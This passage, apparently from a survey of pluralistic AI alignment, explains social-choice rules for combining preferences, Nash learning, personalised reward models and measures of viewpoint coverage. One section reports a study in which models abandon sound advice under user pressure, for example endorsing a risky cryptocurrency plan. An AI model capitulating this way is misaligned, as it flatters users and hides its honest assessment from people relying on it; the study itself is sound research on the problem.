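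Zhong and colleagues first fit all the parties' rewards together. They assume that the rewards are different weightings of a few shared patterns in the text, so each party's data help to learn the patterns for everyone. Their algorithm then puts a range of uncertainty around each party's reward. It picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards within those ranges, so a response can't win merely because scant data make it look good.

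Their main result limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best possible Nash welfare. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of text features and $r$ the number of shared patterns. $C$ is smaller when the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. The term with $d$ is usually the largest, and dividing it by $M$ means that the parties share the cost of learning the patterns.

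The Nash product depends on where zero is set, a weakness that more data can't fix. Adding 1 to every value in the X, Y, Z table would not change anyone's choices, but X would then win with a weighted Nash product of 1.62, compared with 1.60 for Z. Zhong and colleagues fix the zero point in advance and acknowledge that a different zero point may lead to a different policy.

They also cover only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. If responses could vary, the weighted Nash product would be highest when the chatbot gave Z three quarters of the time and X one quarter. The groups would then get 0.70 and 0.45 on average, for a weighted product of 0.61.

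### Rules that use only pairwise contests

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't need the numbers in the table. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses together and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

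where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from a rival policy $\pi'$. The solution wins at least half its contests against any rival.

The preference model can start as a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, which the developer then refines on human choices. The model being trained then writes one response, and an opponent, a blend of that model and its starting version, writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first response. Munos and colleagues prove that the process converges when the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, which isn't possible in a large language model.

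Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, follows a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery. The rule gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat this one on average in majority contests. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. X beats Y and Z by 70 to 30, so Nash learning gives everyone X, as it would if only 51 per cent preferred X.

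A maximal lottery spreads its probability over several options only when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups rank colours red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red, then two thirds of people prefer red to blue, two thirds blue to green, and two thirds green to red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 2,048 simulated choices from such a population. The copy trained towards a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time. The copy trained with RLHF named green every time, although the data favoured no colour.

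In another test, three people in five ranked blue first and red second, and the other two ranked red first and blue last. RLHF chose red and the lottery chose blue. When the researchers removed green, which nobody ranked first, RLHF switched to blue and the lottery still chose blue.

Munos and colleagues argue that a lottery also reflects diversity more steadily than a fitted reward. In their example of a cycle, if the three groups make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of people, the responses get 34, 34 and 32 per cent of the probability. Small changes in the groups' sizes barely change these probabilities, but could change which response a fitted reward scores highest. This steadiness holds only for cycles. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that with just two responses, a shift from 49 to 51 per cent support takes a response from never appearing to always appearing.

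Nash learning is also less robust to paraphrases than it seems. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are. Nash learning can also give 30 per cent of people nothing, despite its strong worst-case guarantee for average utility.

### Giving each favourite a share

Kim and colleagues want a response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. The simplest way would be to draw a person at random and give that person's favourite, which in the example means X 70 per cent of the time and Y 30 per cent. But pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank each response first. Here, X beats Y, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each by 70 to 30. The results would be the same if 40 per cent of people ranked the responses X–Z–Y, 30 per cent X–Y–Z and 30 per cent Z–Y–X, even though Y would then be nobody's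 favourite.

Comparisons do set an upper limit. If only 30 per cent of people prefer Z to X, no more than 30 per cent can rank Z first. Each response's limit $u_i$ is therefore its lowest win rate against any other response, and Kim and colleagues set

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The limits are 0.7 for X and 0.3 each for Y and Z, so the policy gives X 54 per cent of the time and Y and Z 23 per cent each, although nobody ranks Z first. X and Y, the two options that people do rank first, each get 77 per cent of their proportional share. To apply this to a language model, the developer trains one model to estimate the limits and then trains the language model to match the resulting probabilities.

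The rule limits what a group can gain by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that a group can't push its favourite's probability above the midpoint between the group's share and 100 per cent, which is 65 per cent for a group of 30 per cent. A group can still gain something by lying, though. If the 70 per cent pretended to prefer Y to Z, Z's limit would fall to zero, and the policy would become 70 per cent X and 30 per cent Y. The average value for the 70 per cent would rise from 0.72 to 0.76.

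Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule, because no rule can always choose the response that beats all others while giving every favourite a share. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the policy between the two aims. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, the policy won 60 per cent of contests against a random film, and the worst-served group got 49 per cent of its proportional share. At the majority end, the figures were 78 per cent and zero, about the same as for RLHF and Nash learning.

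Results for language models are weaker. In an invented survey about favourite colours, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, gave the worst-served colour only 9 per cent of its proportional share even at the most proportional setting, and a standard training method gave it nothing. Drawing responses at random also doesn't match them to the people who want them, so someone in the 30 per cent would still get X more than half the time.

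### Letting personal reward models vote

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, holds a vote on each answer instead of training the language model on a combined reward. The objective is whatever the chosen voting rule counts as winning. The system works in three stages:

1. From many people's comparisons, the developer learns a small set of reward functions that capture the main ways people differ. Each person's own reward model is a weighted sum of these.
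2. When a prompt arrives, the language model drafts several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, a voting rule picks the winner, and the user sees that answer.
3. As values change, the developer asks new people a few questions and estimates their weights. The basic reward functions stay fixed, so this is much cheaper than retraining.

Freedman tested the idea with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She represented their values as weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority, and set the weights by hand. Reward models fitted to twenty comparisons per juror ordered 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of answers correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: the Borda count, the Copeland rule, plurality (the answer with the most first places wins) and instant run-off,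 which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases, but the results were different for mixed juries. Each cell shows whose preferred answer won most often and the share of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries in which it won.

| Question | Plurality | Instant run-off | Borda | Copeland |
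|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th century (55%) | 16th century (67%) | 20th century (66%) | 20th century (66%) |
| Marriage | 16th century (47%) | 16th century (41%) | 20th century (70%) | 20th century (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 16th and 20th (63%) | 16th and 20th (88%) | 16th and 20th (93%) | 16th and 20th (81%) |

On the first two questions, the rules that rely on first places chose the 16th-century juries' answer, while those that use whole rankings chose the answer of the 20th-century juries, whose values mostly lie between those of the other two. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn, since under instant run-off the most frequent answer about marriage won in only 41 per cent of juries.

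Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. This is plausible, but the amount of disagreement can't fully explain when the rule matters. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were nearly as unrelated to each other as those of the mixed juries, yet all four rules gave the same result on all three questions. Because the values were assigned by hand, the test also can't show how real people would vote.

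An open vote is easier to inspect than a pooled reward, but it doesn't necessarily protect minorities. Plurality, instant run-off, Borda and Copeland would all choose X over Y and Z, because most jurors rank it first. The jury also can't choose Z if the language model never proposes it.

Freedman also considers how long jurors should serve. Keeping jurors from earlier rounds of recruitment makes the jury larger, but its values may be out of date. If the public's values change by at most $\delta$ between rounds, drawing on the last five rounds adds at most $2\delta$ to the gap between the jury's values and the public's.

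### What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
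- No single person's ranking always prevails.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems through RLHF while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. It also uses a result by the economist Amartya Sen to argue that a democratic method can't let more than one person build in their private ethical preferences regardless of what others want.

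Acceptable rules can still exist despite these conclusions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual response is to relax the fourth condition and let other options affect the order of two. Many rules then become available, but they can produce different results, and the theorem doesn't help to choose among them. In an example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, instant run-off and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

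Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it does not cover welfare rules, which use the sizes of the values. If Z were worth 0.25 to the 70 per cent and 0.1 to the 30 per cent, both groups would rank the three responses as before, but maximin and the weighted Nash product would switch from Z to Y.

Lotteries are another option, since they don't have to produce a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that meets adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. This is a good argument for using them instead of the Borda count, but it doesn't show that they are fair to a permanent minority, because the conditions don't require that.

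### Comparing values, strategic feedback and the choice of groups

Welfare rules avoid Arrow's result by assuming that one group's 0.6 means something next to another's. The rules need this assumption to different degrees:

| Rule | Multiply all of one group's values by a positive number | Add a number to all of one group's values |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Can change the choice | No effect |
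| Weighted Nash product | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

Doubling the 30 per cent's values gives Z the highest weighted average, and tripling them gives Y the highest. Adding 1 to them makes X the result under both maximin and the Nash product.

Comparisons can't determine the right numbers, because adding a constant to all of a person's values wouldn't change their choices, and because those choices show how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Halpern and colleagues mention that response times may give some information about how strongly people feel. A developer could also rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, but then a person with a slight preference about tone would count as much as a person whose student grant depends on the answer.

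People can also gain by exaggerating under a weighted average. If the 30 per cent behaved as though their values were three times as large, the weighted average would give them Y, worth 1 to them, instead of X, worth nothing. Under maximin, people can gain by appearing badly off. The 70 per cent could get X by claiming that Y and Z were both worth less than zero to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' method can be manipulated in this way.

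In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the first person rates honestly, the average is 5, but by giving a 0 they can lower it to 4, closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 either way, but it also ignores how far the first person's rating is from the others.

The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the 70 per cent consist of 60 per cent who value Z at 0.7 and 10 per cent who value it at 0, while all of them value X and Y as before. Their average value for Z is still 0.6. If the developer treats them as one group, maximin picks Z. If the developer treats the 10 per cent as a separate group, X and Z are each worth 0 to at least one group, so maximin picks Y, which is worth only 0.2 to 70 per cent of people. The Nash product also switches to Y. The weighted average still picks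 X, because splitting a group doesn't change the total.

Weights raise a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues count every party equally, whatever its size. With equal weights, X averages 0.5 while Y and Z tie at 0.6, so even the average no longer favours the majority's choice. Zhong and colleagues describe equal weights as a normative choice and take the set of parties as given. In MaxMin-RLHF, the algorithm sorts people into groups, but the developer still decides how many.

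### When everyone has the same favourite

The choice of rule matters much less if there is a shared optimum. Suppose a fourth response, W, is worth 1 to both groups. The weighted average, the Nash product and the minimum are all 1 for W, and no other response does as well on any of them. More generally, a shared optimum gives every party its highest possible value, so a rule whose score never falls when someone's value rises can't rank anything above it. Maximin may allow a tie with another response that is just as good for the worst-off group, but the developer can break the tie by choosing the response that is better for the other groups.

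Pairwise rules are less dependable. If people choose at random when they're indifferent, W beats X by 65 to 35, Y by 85 to 15 and Z by 100 to 0, so Nash learning always gives W. Kim and colleagues' proportional rule gives W only 57 per cent of the time, because some people like X or Y as much as W. It would give W every time if everyone strictly preferred W.

The rules' choices differ further when the groups nearly agree. If W were worth 0.99 to each group, the three welfare rules would still choose it. But the 70 per cent would slightly prefer X, so Nash learning would give everyone X if people always chose what they preferred. Compared with W, each person in the majority would gain 0.01 and each person in the minority would lose 0.99. If people instead chose by the Bradley–Terry model, the majority would pick between X and W almost at random, the minority would nearly always pick W, and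 Nash learning would choose W.

### Counting the developer as a party

Welfare rules don't require every party to be a group of users. Suppose the developer values X at 0.5, Y at 1 and Z at 0.1, perhaps because Y brings in the most revenue. If one company has the same weight as one user among millions, the weighted average and the Nash product don't noticeably change. If the company's weight is $w$ and the two groups share the rest in proportion to their sizes, the rules respond very differently:

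| Rule | Choice without the developer | Developer's weight needed for Y to win |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | X | More than 34% |
| Weighted Nash product | Z | More than 21% |
| Maximin | Z | None, as soon as the developer counts as a party |

Maximin protects whoever is worst off, and under Z that is now the developer. The rule therefore selects a single company's favourite response, even though that response has a value of only 0.2 for 70 per cent of users. The company also has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and users can't easily check its figures.

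Whether a company's revenue should count as welfare is a separate question. Revenue may matter to users indirectly, since a service that loses money may close. The developer could allow for this by ruling out responses it can't afford and then applying a welfare rule to the users alone. This would keep revenue from outweighing users' interests among the affordable responses, but the developer would still decide what it could afford.

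If W is worth 1 to the developer as well as to both groups, all three rules choose it whatever the weights. If W is worth 0 to the developer, the weighted average still chooses it until the developer's weight reaches about 36 per cent. Maximin picks Y however small the developer's weight, even though W is every user's favourite.

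## Can one system give different answers to different people?

Ann likes outputs A and B, Ben likes B and C, and Cem likes A and C, so no single output pleases all three, and any policy they share will sometimes disappoint one of them. A system that answers each person separately can please everyone by giving A to Ann and Cem and B to Ben. The developer then only has to accept one of the outputs that each person ranks highest, which is a much weaker condition than requiring one output that suits the developer and all of the public.

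### Three ways to answer a contested question

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented example, 50 per cent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to do so with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

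| Aim | What the system does | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all three positions in one answer | Whether the answer covers the positions people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a requested standpoint, such as priority for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer is faithful to that standpoint |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives one position at a time, each as often as people hold it | Whether the shares match 50, 30 and 20 per cent |

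The first aim takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures:

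$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported positions in the answer}}{\text{all supported positions}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{supported positions in the answer}}{\text{all positions in the answer}}.$$

If nobody supports a city-wide ban on cars, an answer that lists broad expansion, exemptions and the ban scores two thirds on both measures. Without the second measure, a model could raise its score by listing as many positions as possible. Even a valid list can mislead by making a fringe position look as well supported as a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has.

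To steer a model toward a standpoint, the developer can describe the standpoint to it, show it examples of a person's past answers, or train a separate model. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can change its answer without becoming more faithful. If asked to answer as an older resident, it may produce a stereotype. Their test is whether the instruction brings the model's answers closer to what older residents actually said. They also recommend including questions on which the groups barely differ, where a faithful model's answers should hardly change.

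A common measure for the third aim is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the public's. A model that gives the three positions 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time is 0.1 away from the target. But a perfect overall score can hide large errors. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group support a proposal, a model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split.

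Varying a system's answers in proportion to the views in a population is useful for simulating a survey. It is a poor way to advise a resident, because someone who asks only once might hear only the position that a fifth of people hold.

### What ordinary training does to the range of answers

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that the training that turns models into assistants made their answers less like those of American survey respondents. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues extended the comparison to more models and to survey questions that people in several countries had answered. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answer shares are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after this training, and the distance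 also rose in almost every other comparison.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gave a more favourable account of this narrowing. The study asked a smaller Llama 2 model 434 short questions on controversial topics. Before alignment training, the model mostly took one side. Afterwards, its answers were about eleven times as long and presented both sides much more often. The material it left out was mostly unhelpful. On this account, training reduced the variety between answers but increased the variety within each one.

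Later work found a loss that longer answers don't make up for. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested newer models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Assistant training moved the models further from the target shares in 20 of 21 comparisons, all except a task about drawing balls from an urn. It also made them harder to steer. The steering tests gave each model several examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had it predict the next. Training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill in the same format, it lowered accuracy in only two of 24. The trained models could still learn from examples, but they seemed to have trouble departing from their usual answers.

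Spectrum tuning, the paper's remedy, starts from the raw text predictor. Each training example describes a source of answers, such as a particular survey respondent, and then lists many answers from that source in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. Since many answers fit the same description, it does best by spreading its probability across them in proportion to how often each occurs.

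On datasets the models hadn't seen, spectrum tuning matched the target shares better than the raw predictor in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. The researchers also asked each version of Google's model 100 times for an answer to a task with many valid ones. The spectrum-tuned version gave about 40 different valid answers on average, while the ordinary assistant gave about six.

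The improvement in predicting individuals was much smaller. Google's model correctly predicted 42.6 per cent of people's answers to the World Values Survey after spectrum tuning, compared with 40.4 per cent for the assistant. But its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely, with an average gap of less than 1 percentage point, compared with 22 for the assistant. That matters when an assistant has to decide whether to ask someone what they want. However, spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than assistants on standard tests of ability, so a developer can't simply replace an assistant with a spectrum-tuned model.

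### Training a model to present several views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model directly for covering a range of views:

1. They start with a dataset of social situations, each with at least five different perspectives on it.
2. They train a second model to recognise when a perspective in a reply matches one on the list. Each listed perspective can be matched only once, so paraphrases of one view don't count as several.
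3. The main model writes a group of replies to each prompt. A reply earns most of its reward for the share of listed perspectives it covers, and a smaller part for keeping its perspectives distinct and following a set format.
4. Training makes replies that score above their group's average more likely.

The reward for distinctness also kept the replies from growing. Without it, the model wrote longer and longer replies to pick up more matches.

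On situations from the same dataset that were held out of training, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 out of 100 for matching the listed perspectives. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, even when explicitly asked for several perspectives, as did an earlier system that merges the answers of several community-specific models. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428, on OP-Bench, a separate benchmark of social and political questions, so some of the smaller model's lead on the first test probably came from learning how that dataset words its perspectives. Training still helped on OP-Bench, where the same small model had scored 0.337 with prompting alone.

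A language model wrote the dataset's perspectives and people then reviewed them, so their range depends partly on what the model generated rather than only on what people think. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this range may lean towards majority values. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none tested coverage for individual countries or subgroups. Researchers therefore know little about whether members of a minority would recognise their own views in these answers.

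### A reward model for each person

Steering works best if the system knows what a person wants without a long description. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, learn a separate reward function for each person while sharing most of the data. They assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of a few prototypes. In one version of the method, person $i$'s reward for an output is

$$r_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,r_k(x),$$

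where the $r_k$ are the prototypes' rewards and the weights $w_{ik}$ add up to 1. Suppose one prototype gives long summaries a reward of 1 and short ones 0, and the other does the reverse. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values a long summary at 0.8 and a short one at 0.2, and under the Bradley–Terry model picks the long one 65 per cent of the time. Everyone's choices help to train the prototypes. For a new person, the developer only has to estimate the weights.

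The main test used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The figures are the percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised method | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL needed only ten choices from each new person to reach this accuracy. However, the dataset defined preferences by length alone, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. If there are only two kinds of people and they choose consistently, one choice is enough to tell them apart. The result shows that PAL can place new people among known types, but not how many choices it would need for people who differ in many ways. On a dataset of choices between generated pictures, PAL beat the best earlier model by only 2.5 per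 cent, though with a far smaller model.

### A few reward functions for a whole population

PAL requires data showing which choices came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires only the share of people who chose each reply. The method trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two replies, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer X to Y, functions with 60 per cent of the weight should score X higher.

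Exact calibration for every pair is usually too much to ask, so they limit the average squared error instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}-p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer the first reply and $\hat{p}$ is the weight of the functions that do. On a 60–40 split, one function that sides with the majority has an error of $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. Two functions that disagree, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, have none.

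The number of functions needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. If the developer could copy the reward functions of $k$ people drawn at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the error would be at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a number of functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

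Their practical method trains the reward functions one after another, each on the errors that the previous ones left. They tested it on four datasets, with average majorities of 63 to 84 per cent, and built eight functions for each from Llama-3-8B. Two to four functions were enough to get a lower error than the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

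Several functions can easily win that comparison when people are deeply divided. If every pair split 63 to 37, copying two random people would give an expected error of 0.117, compared with 0.137 for always siding with the majority. At 84 to 16, it would take six random people to beat the majority, so doing it with two to four trained functions was a better result. The comparison also leaves out that a single Bradley–Terry reward can express a 60–40 split through a small difference in reward. The case for several functions is stronger when the rewards are used to train language models, because training a model hard on one reward can cause preference collapse, while training a separate model on each function keeps their differences.

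The system can use the resulting models to serve any of the three aims, by showing or merging all their answers, letting users choose the model that suits them, or picking one at random according to the weights. Users may not find a model that fits them well, because many different mixtures of people can produce the same pairwise shares. A reward function in the set may therefore match nobody, for example by combining one group's view of taxes with another group's view of immigration.

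### Can a few rankings stand for many?

A reward function ranks outputs, so choosing a few functions to represent a population means compressing many rankings into a few. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the smaller set can treat every pair of options proportionally. Suppose two rankings have to represent four people. If at least two of the four prefer X to Y, at least one ranking should put X higher, and if all four do, both rankings should. The researchers call this pairwise proportionality and prove that it isn't always possible. With two or more output rankings, and at least two more people than rankings, some sets of preferences cannot be represented this way.

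The proof for four people and two rankings uses 24 options in four loops of six. Around each loop, preferences that two people hold alternate with preferences that all four hold. No ranking can satisfy a whole loop, since it would have to place an option above itself, so the two rankings must divide the two-person preferences between them. More unanimous preferences join the four loops in a ring. As a result, any ranking that satisfies all the unanimous preferences must violate every two-person preference in at least one loop. The other ranking would then have to satisfy that whole loop, which is impossible.

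Such conflicts may be rare in practice. For four people and two rankings, an exhaustive search found none with up to seven options. The impossibility also disappears for two restricted kinds of preference:

- **Single-peaked preferences.** The options lie on a line, and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction.
- **Single-crossing preferences.** The people stand on a line so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers the first is on one side of everyone who prefers the second.

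Residents' preferences over the three positions on car-free streets look single-peaked, with exemptions in the middle between broad expansion and current access. But one resident who thinks exemptions are unenforceable, and prefers either extreme to them, breaks that pattern. Positions in disputes that involve several values are even less likely to fit on a single line.

The impossibility result is compatible with the result about calibrated sets because the latter allows small errors and averages them over many pairs. A set can do well on average and still misrepresent people on the question they care about most.

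Pairwise proportional rankings can also fail to put a popular favourite first. Suppose two people rank three options A–B–C, one ranks them B–C–A and one C–A–B. The output rankings B–A–C and C–A–B represent every pair proportionally, but neither puts A first, although half the people do. Halpern, Liu and colleagues show that a different guarantee can always be met. If half the people put the same options at the top, in any order, at least half the output rankings do too, apart from rounding. This guarantee is probably more useful for a system that shows users each reward function's top answer.

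### Decisions that people share

An assistant can give one resident arguments for car-free streets and another resident arguments against them, but the council has to make one decision about each street for everyone. This brings back the problem of combining preferences into one policy.

Effects on third parties are harder to notice. Suppose a navigation assistant learns that some drivers care only about speed and sends them down a quiet residential street. This suits the drivers but increases traffic for the residents. Even if the developer has learned each driver's reward function accurately, it won't include the residents' losses. Similarly, a reply tailored to the manager who wants to avoid hiring women would serve him at the applicants' expense. In such cases, the public as a whole is better off if users can't make the system do whatever they want.

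Personalisation can also reinforce the views people already have, as it tended to do when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' own ratings. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues mention echo chambers as one reason to keep their set of reward functions small, but they don't test whether this helps. A small set may not help, because someone who always uses the model closest to their own outlook hears only one outlook, however many models the system offers. Presenting several views in one answer is a more direct remedy, though people may not want it.

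### When a model gives in to the user

Suppose 60 per cent of users favour car-free streets and 40 per cent oppose them, and an assistant tells each user they are right. Its answers match the split in opinion exactly, but no user hears the other side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, therefore argue that tests of pluralism have to examine what happens within a conversation.

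In each of the paper's 198 prompts, a user asks for advice while stating a contested view, then insists on it without offering a new reason. In the paper's example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns of the risk, the user calls it too cautious, and the model endorses the plan.

Three independent annotators judged the models' replies to the pressure. A reply earned points on a "repair" score only if it acknowledged the limits of its own perspective, named the disagreement, and either held its position or gave a reason for changing it. GPT-4o received 100 of the prompts.

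| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position based on reasons | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that only gave in to pressure | 49% | 62% |
| Average repair score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The first row overstates the problem. In a third of the prompts, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it wasn't necessarily a mistake. The annotators also had to count doubtful changes as giving in, which probably inflates the third row. The conversations were scripted, and newer models have replaced both of the models tested.

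The pattern across subjects is more worrying, because repair scores were lowest on personal and professional matters, where people can reasonably hold different values and pluralism matters most. Scores were highest when evidence could check the user's claim. A user who asks for the best case for a view knows that the answer argues one side, but if the model drops its own assessment under pressure, the user may mistake the new answer for a second, independent opinion.

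### The developer sets the bounds

All these methods choose among outputs that the developer allows. If $B$ is the set of allowed outputs, the most that a personalised system can offer person $i$ is

$$\max_{x \in B} r_i(x).$$

If the developer allows both A and B, the system can give Ann, Ben and Cem each an output they like. If the developer allows only A, the system can't do this for Ben, however accurately it predicts his tastes.

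A developer can allow an output that it doesn't rank highest. In the blood-test example, the developer who sells advertising by the minute values the slow answer at 4, the warm reply that never answers at 3, and the answer with a question for the doctor at 1. If it allows any output it values at 1 or more, patients can have the answer with the question, which is one of their favourites. If it raises the minimum to 2, they can choose only between the slow answer and the warm reply.

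Sorensen and colleagues include such limits in their definitions. Users can customise a system only within its guardrails, and safety rules can exclude views from the reasonable range. Many people would support some of these limits, such as a refusal to write hate speech, but a developer can also use them to leave out views that are merely awkward for it.

*POW* (2025), an audit of the political views that models will express, found that the range varies by provider. Most models seemed unable to present the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right, as a standard political quiz defines them. The audit can't show whether developers chose this limit or the models picked it up from their training data, but users face it either way.

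Developers also control which version of a model people can use. *Spectrum Tuning* recommends raw text predictors over assistants for some kinds of steering, but notes that many companies restrict access to them. It leaves open whether a company can offer a highly steerable model and keep its safety limits.

A system's limits can also be hard to see from its answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared how language models behave in different roles on questions without a consensus. The models gave balanced answers and could argue either side in a debate, but as judges they took sides, for example in favour of vegetarianism. If a developer uses such a judge to score replies during training, the judge's leanings could narrow what the next model will say.

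Even pairwise-calibrated rewards leave the developer a choice about whom to exclude. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest removing reward functions that disagree with people unusually often, because these might endorse behaviour that most people would reject. They prove that extreme outliers can hold only a limited share of the weight in a well-calibrated set, so removing them does limited damage. But this guarantee is reassuring only where people mostly agree. On their most divided dataset, even the best reward function would disagree with a randomly chosen person at least 37 per cent of the time. The proof shows that outliers hold less than half the weight only if an outlier is defined as a function that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one. Three times 37 per cent is more than 100 per cent, so no function could count as an outlier on that dataset. A developer could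 use a stricter cut-off, but the theorem doesn't limit how much of the public's disagreement that would remove. People whose views fall outside the cut-off would have to look for another provider.

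## Can the overlap be made larger?

Whether a shared optimum exists depends partly on things people can change. Someone can think of a better output, a government can change what the developer earns from each output, and users who dislike one provider's choices can switch to another.

### Looking for new options

A new output creates a shared optimum only if each party likes it at least as much as its favorite among the old ones. The developer who sells advertising by the minute values the slow answer about the blood test most, at 4, while the public values the two quick answers most, at 3. Suppose a designer comes up with a short answer followed by an explanation that curious patients can open. If the developer values it at 4 or more and the public at 3 or more, it is a shared optimum. If the public values it at only 2.9, it is a good compromise but not a shared optimum.

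Knowing what people already agree on is a useful first step. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) defines this agreement formally. In its example, a car accident forces a choice between two groups. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another prefers the reverse. Both may still accept that one adult and four children are at least as important as two adults and three children without the dogs. The first person's preference implies this, since removing the dogs can't make that group more important. The second person can accept it if they favored the group with the dogs only because of the dogs.

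For George and Ozaki, a middle ground is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

1. The statements are compatible with each other and say something that could be false.
2. If everyone's preferences are compatible, the middle ground amounts to all of them together.
3. Each statement is compatible with every single preference that anyone has stated.
4. Each statement follows from what at least one person has said.
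5. No stronger set of statements meets the first four conditions.

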